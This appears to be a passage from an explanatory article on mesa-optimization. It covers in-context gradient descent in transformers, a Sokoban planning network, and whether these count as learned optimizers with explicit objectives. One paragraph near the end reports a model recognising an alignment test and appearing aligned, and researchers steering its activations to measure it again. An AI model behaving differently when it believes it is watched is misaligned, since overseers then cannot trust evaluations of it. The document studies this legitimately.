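$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2.$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is the item at position $t'$. Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives a rule that predicts

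$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'} \cdot s_t).$$

In the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before. With $\eta = 0.01$, the prediction for the next number is $0.01 \times (4 \times 16 + 2 \times 8) = 0.8$, and the correct answer is 1. One step has moved the multiplier from 0 to 0.4, most of the way to the correct value of 0.5.

A simplified attention head, one without softmax, can compute the same sum. It compares the current item with each earlier item and adds up the items that followed those earlier ones, giving more weight where the match is closer. A single layer can therefore carry out a full step of gradient descent without changing the network's own weights.

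Von Oswald and colleagues found that training leads one-layer networks of this simplified kind to almost exactly this solution. By also letting the step size and the starting rule vary, they could reproduce the trained layer's outputs perfectly. For deeper simplified networks, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200 reproduced the trained network with almost no loss. As well as taking steps, the layers of these deeper networks transform the data so that a single step lands closer to the best answer.

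The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct. Their first layer learns to combine each item with the one before it, as the method requires. Probes predict the next item with increasing accuracy in later layers. As the sequence gets longer, the errors of networks with three and seven attention layers fall almost exactly like those of the proposed method run for three and seven steps. The researchers tuned the method to perform well rather than to imitate the networks, so the match is informative. But another algorithm with similar errors would also fit.

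Von Oswald and colleagues call this a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on squared error if the starting items meet a certain condition. The mesa-optimizer recovers the true rule behind the sequences only under a stronger condition. In this branch of learning theory, "mesa-optimizer" means any trained network that runs an optimization algorithm, whatever the algorithm is for.

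### Why critics do not see an agent

When von Oswald's group published an earlier result about networks trained directly on regression, critics objected that the training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after a network answers. It measures how well a rule fits numbers the network has already read, so it provides no reason to gather resources or resist correction. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also says that in-context regression does not amount to agentic behaviour.

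Defenders replied that the 2019 definition does not require agency. If it did, gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues use as their main example of an optimizer, would not count as one. Defenders also thought the result undermined one argument against mesa-optimization, that training would be unlikely to find an internal optimization algorithm. The result does not address the argument that training would not favour optimizers that care about consequences.

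Another objection is that the network does not represent its objective. The prediction formula above contains no squared error, only a weighted sum. Someone could give a general gradient-descent program a different measure of error, such as the absolute difference, and it would minimise that instead, but the transformer has no place to put one. According to this critic, if such a network counts as an optimizer, so does every program, because one can always invent a function that the program's behaviour maximises.

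Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point about bottle caps. They distinguish a mesa-objective, which a system uses in its search, from a behavioural objective, which an observer could infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that objective is of no interest.

One participant accepted that an optimizer should be able to take a new objective, then asked how strict this test should be. Suppose a transformer could switch between three measures of error depending on its prompt, or when researchers changed one number inside it. It is unclear whether either kind of switching would pass the test, or how much of a circuit researchers could rewrite before they had built a new one. The participant suspected there might be no sharp cutoff.

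### The claim about the Sokoban network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and their co-authors make the stronger claim that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Unlike a network that does in-context regression, their DRC acts in an environment, and its plans are about the consequences of its actions.

They list four parts of a search algorithm: a way to represent states, a model of which states follow from which actions, a heuristic for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan. They then match parts of the network to this list. To test for pruning beyond the dead-end level described earlier, they collected moments from 512 levels when a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative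 value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as inhibition between directions.

They also argue that the network has learned a value function that differs from the reward, because the path activations leave out the penalty of 0.1 points per step. To show this, they built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set the network's starting memory so that each route was complete except for its last two squares. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter.

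If the rest of its walking is the same, the agent loses 0.6 points by taking the six extra squares. The shorter route therefore scores higher on the base objective in both versions of the experiment, but the network's choice depends on which route connects first and how strongly. The researchers consider this a harmless example of the gap between base objective and mesa-objective that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

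But this result can be explained without a different objective. Shorter routes do connect first in normal play, so the network may have a rough method for finding short routes that fails when researchers start it from an artificial state. Filan raised the general problem in his 2021 interview with Hubinger. A program written to maximise something often misses the exact maximum, and an observer could call it a flawed maximiser of the stated objective or a perfect maximiser of whatever it achieves. Hubinger answered that the definition applies only to systems whose internal structure contains a fairly coherent search and objective. Researchers would then have to identify both from the mechanism, which nobody has been able to do cleanly for the DRC.

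Researchers can identify what produces the network's preferences, from the kernels that start and extend paths to the inhibition that selects one of them. Changing any of these mechanisms would change which route the network chooses, but none of them explicitly represents the network's objective.

The network's estimate of future reward does seem to account for the plan's length, but the network does not feed that estimate back into its planning.

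In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that this network searches, but they described the rest of their evidence as compatible with both search and heuristics that improve a plan step by step. Bush and colleagues were more favourable, calling their own observations "suggestive" of a search that evaluates plans. The later work on channels resolves much of the doubt about search, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has an explicit objective.

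### What "explicitly represented" has to mean

The verdict on both disputed networks depends on how strictly one reads two words of the definition.

| Meaning of "explicitly represented" | In-context regression | Sokoban DRC |
|---|---|---|
| The computation improves a score that researchers can write down | yes | only roughly |
| Activations rate the options, and the ratings decide | no, it never computes the error | yes |
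| A separate part holds the criterion and could hold a different one | no | not shown |

None of the networks in this research is known to be a mesa-optimizer on the strictest reading of the term. That reading is the useful one for anyone who hopes to find a network's goal and replace it. Jenner also links the usual safety reasons for studying learned search to a compact representation of the objective, and he did not expect to find one in Leela. He pointed out that Leela could search using many chess-specific heuristics without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

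But the strictest reading may exclude too much. When Filan asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer himself, Hubinger said that humans are, although not a central example. He thought people clearly select strategies by some criteria, even though nobody has been able to specify what human values are. If a brain can qualify without anyone locating its objective, it seems unreasonable to require the DRC to have a separate goal component.

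The DRC is therefore best described as a borderline case. There is good evidence that it searches, and it chooses between plans using its ratings of them, so it qualifies as a mesa-optimizer if such ratings are enough. But its objective has to be inferred from how those ratings arise, and the experiments so far fit more than one description of that objective. The claim that the question has been answered "in the affirmative" is too strong unless it comes with a definition of "mesa-optimizer".

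The DRC would not be dangerous even if it were clearly a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about systems whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. The DRC searches over squares on a board, and its kernels encode only how boxes and the agent move.

### Has anyone given one of these networks a new goal?

Retargeting would be strong evidence of an explicit objective, because it requires a search that keeps working after someone replaces the goal. The Sokoban experiments have not shown this, because the edits change a box's route while the task is still to put boxes on targets. Edits to the predicted next target come closer to changing the goal, but they rarely worked, and they were only meant to send the agent to a different existing target.

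Drawing a target on a different square of the board would also send boxes somewhere new, because the network reads its targets from the input, just as a navigation program reads a destination. Researchers would change the goal itself if editing only the criterion made the agent plan for a different result, such as keeping every box off the targets. If the criterion is spread over many kernels, they might have to rewrite much of the planning procedure to do this, and they could no longer claim to have left the search intact.

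Results from the other networks also don't show that they are mesa-optimizers. Spies and colleagues changed a maze transformer's internal map but not its destination. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a new kind of problem, in which the input lists questions with their answers. The networks used these examples without retraining, but they still minimised squared error, so only the data had changed. They also did worse than they could have, because they treated each answer as if it helped to predict the next question, which was unrelated. Jenner thought it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains a retargetable search, which would need what he calls a "goal slot".

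*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) reports the closest result. Editing channels that track the goal's location could partly redirect the agent to other squares. This shows that a network's representation of the goal's location can be edited, but not that the network compares routes to the goal.

### Is this work useful for safety?

In his reflections on the chess study, Jenner called the results interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Only about 10% of his motivation was to find out whether search arises naturally, and another 10% was to obtain a simple example of it to study. About 35% was to gain experience with explaining complex algorithms at a high level. He came to doubt that a vague high-level account of a network would be directly useful for safety, and thought that probes might find the safety-relevant parts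 more easily. He considered the project's technique of using a weaker network to select inputs where the stronger one does something interesting to be useful beyond chess.

The FAR.AI group values the Sokoban network as a "model organism", a simple system that researchers study to learn about more complicated ones. The group hopes its work will encourage others to identify the goals of trained models, so that developers can monitor those goals and correct any that lead to the wrong behaviour in new situations.

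The DRC is well suited to testing methods for finding plans, because researchers can check a decoded plan against what the agent does next. It is less suitable for testing methods that read goals, because nobody has an independent record of the DRC's mesa-objective to check the results against. Garriga-Alonso first built toy models with known rewards, which would allow that check, but he came to regard them as unrealistic.

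Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, questioned the broader ambition of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks, which the Sokoban work shares. His team at Google DeepMind now starts from a safety goal, picks a task on today's models as a proxy for it, and uses the task to check whether an insight is true and useful. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to look for such a check after two weeks.

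One of his examples was an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared perfectly aligned, but it had recognised the test. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so they could try to measure its behaviour again. They did not need to understand how the model worked as a whole.

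The Sokoban researchers have met part of Nanda's standard. They used their account of the network to fix its failures on larger boards, which is objective evidence that the account is at least partly true. This doesn't show that the account helps with safety, because playing Sokoban better is not a safety goal.

Nanda's experience with simple tools also does not transfer directly to the search for hidden objectives. His team found that probes and steering vectors beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but that sparse autoencoders did well when they didn't know what was going on and needed hypotheses. Searching for an unintended mesa-objective is more like the second situation, at least until someone has a guess about what the objective is.
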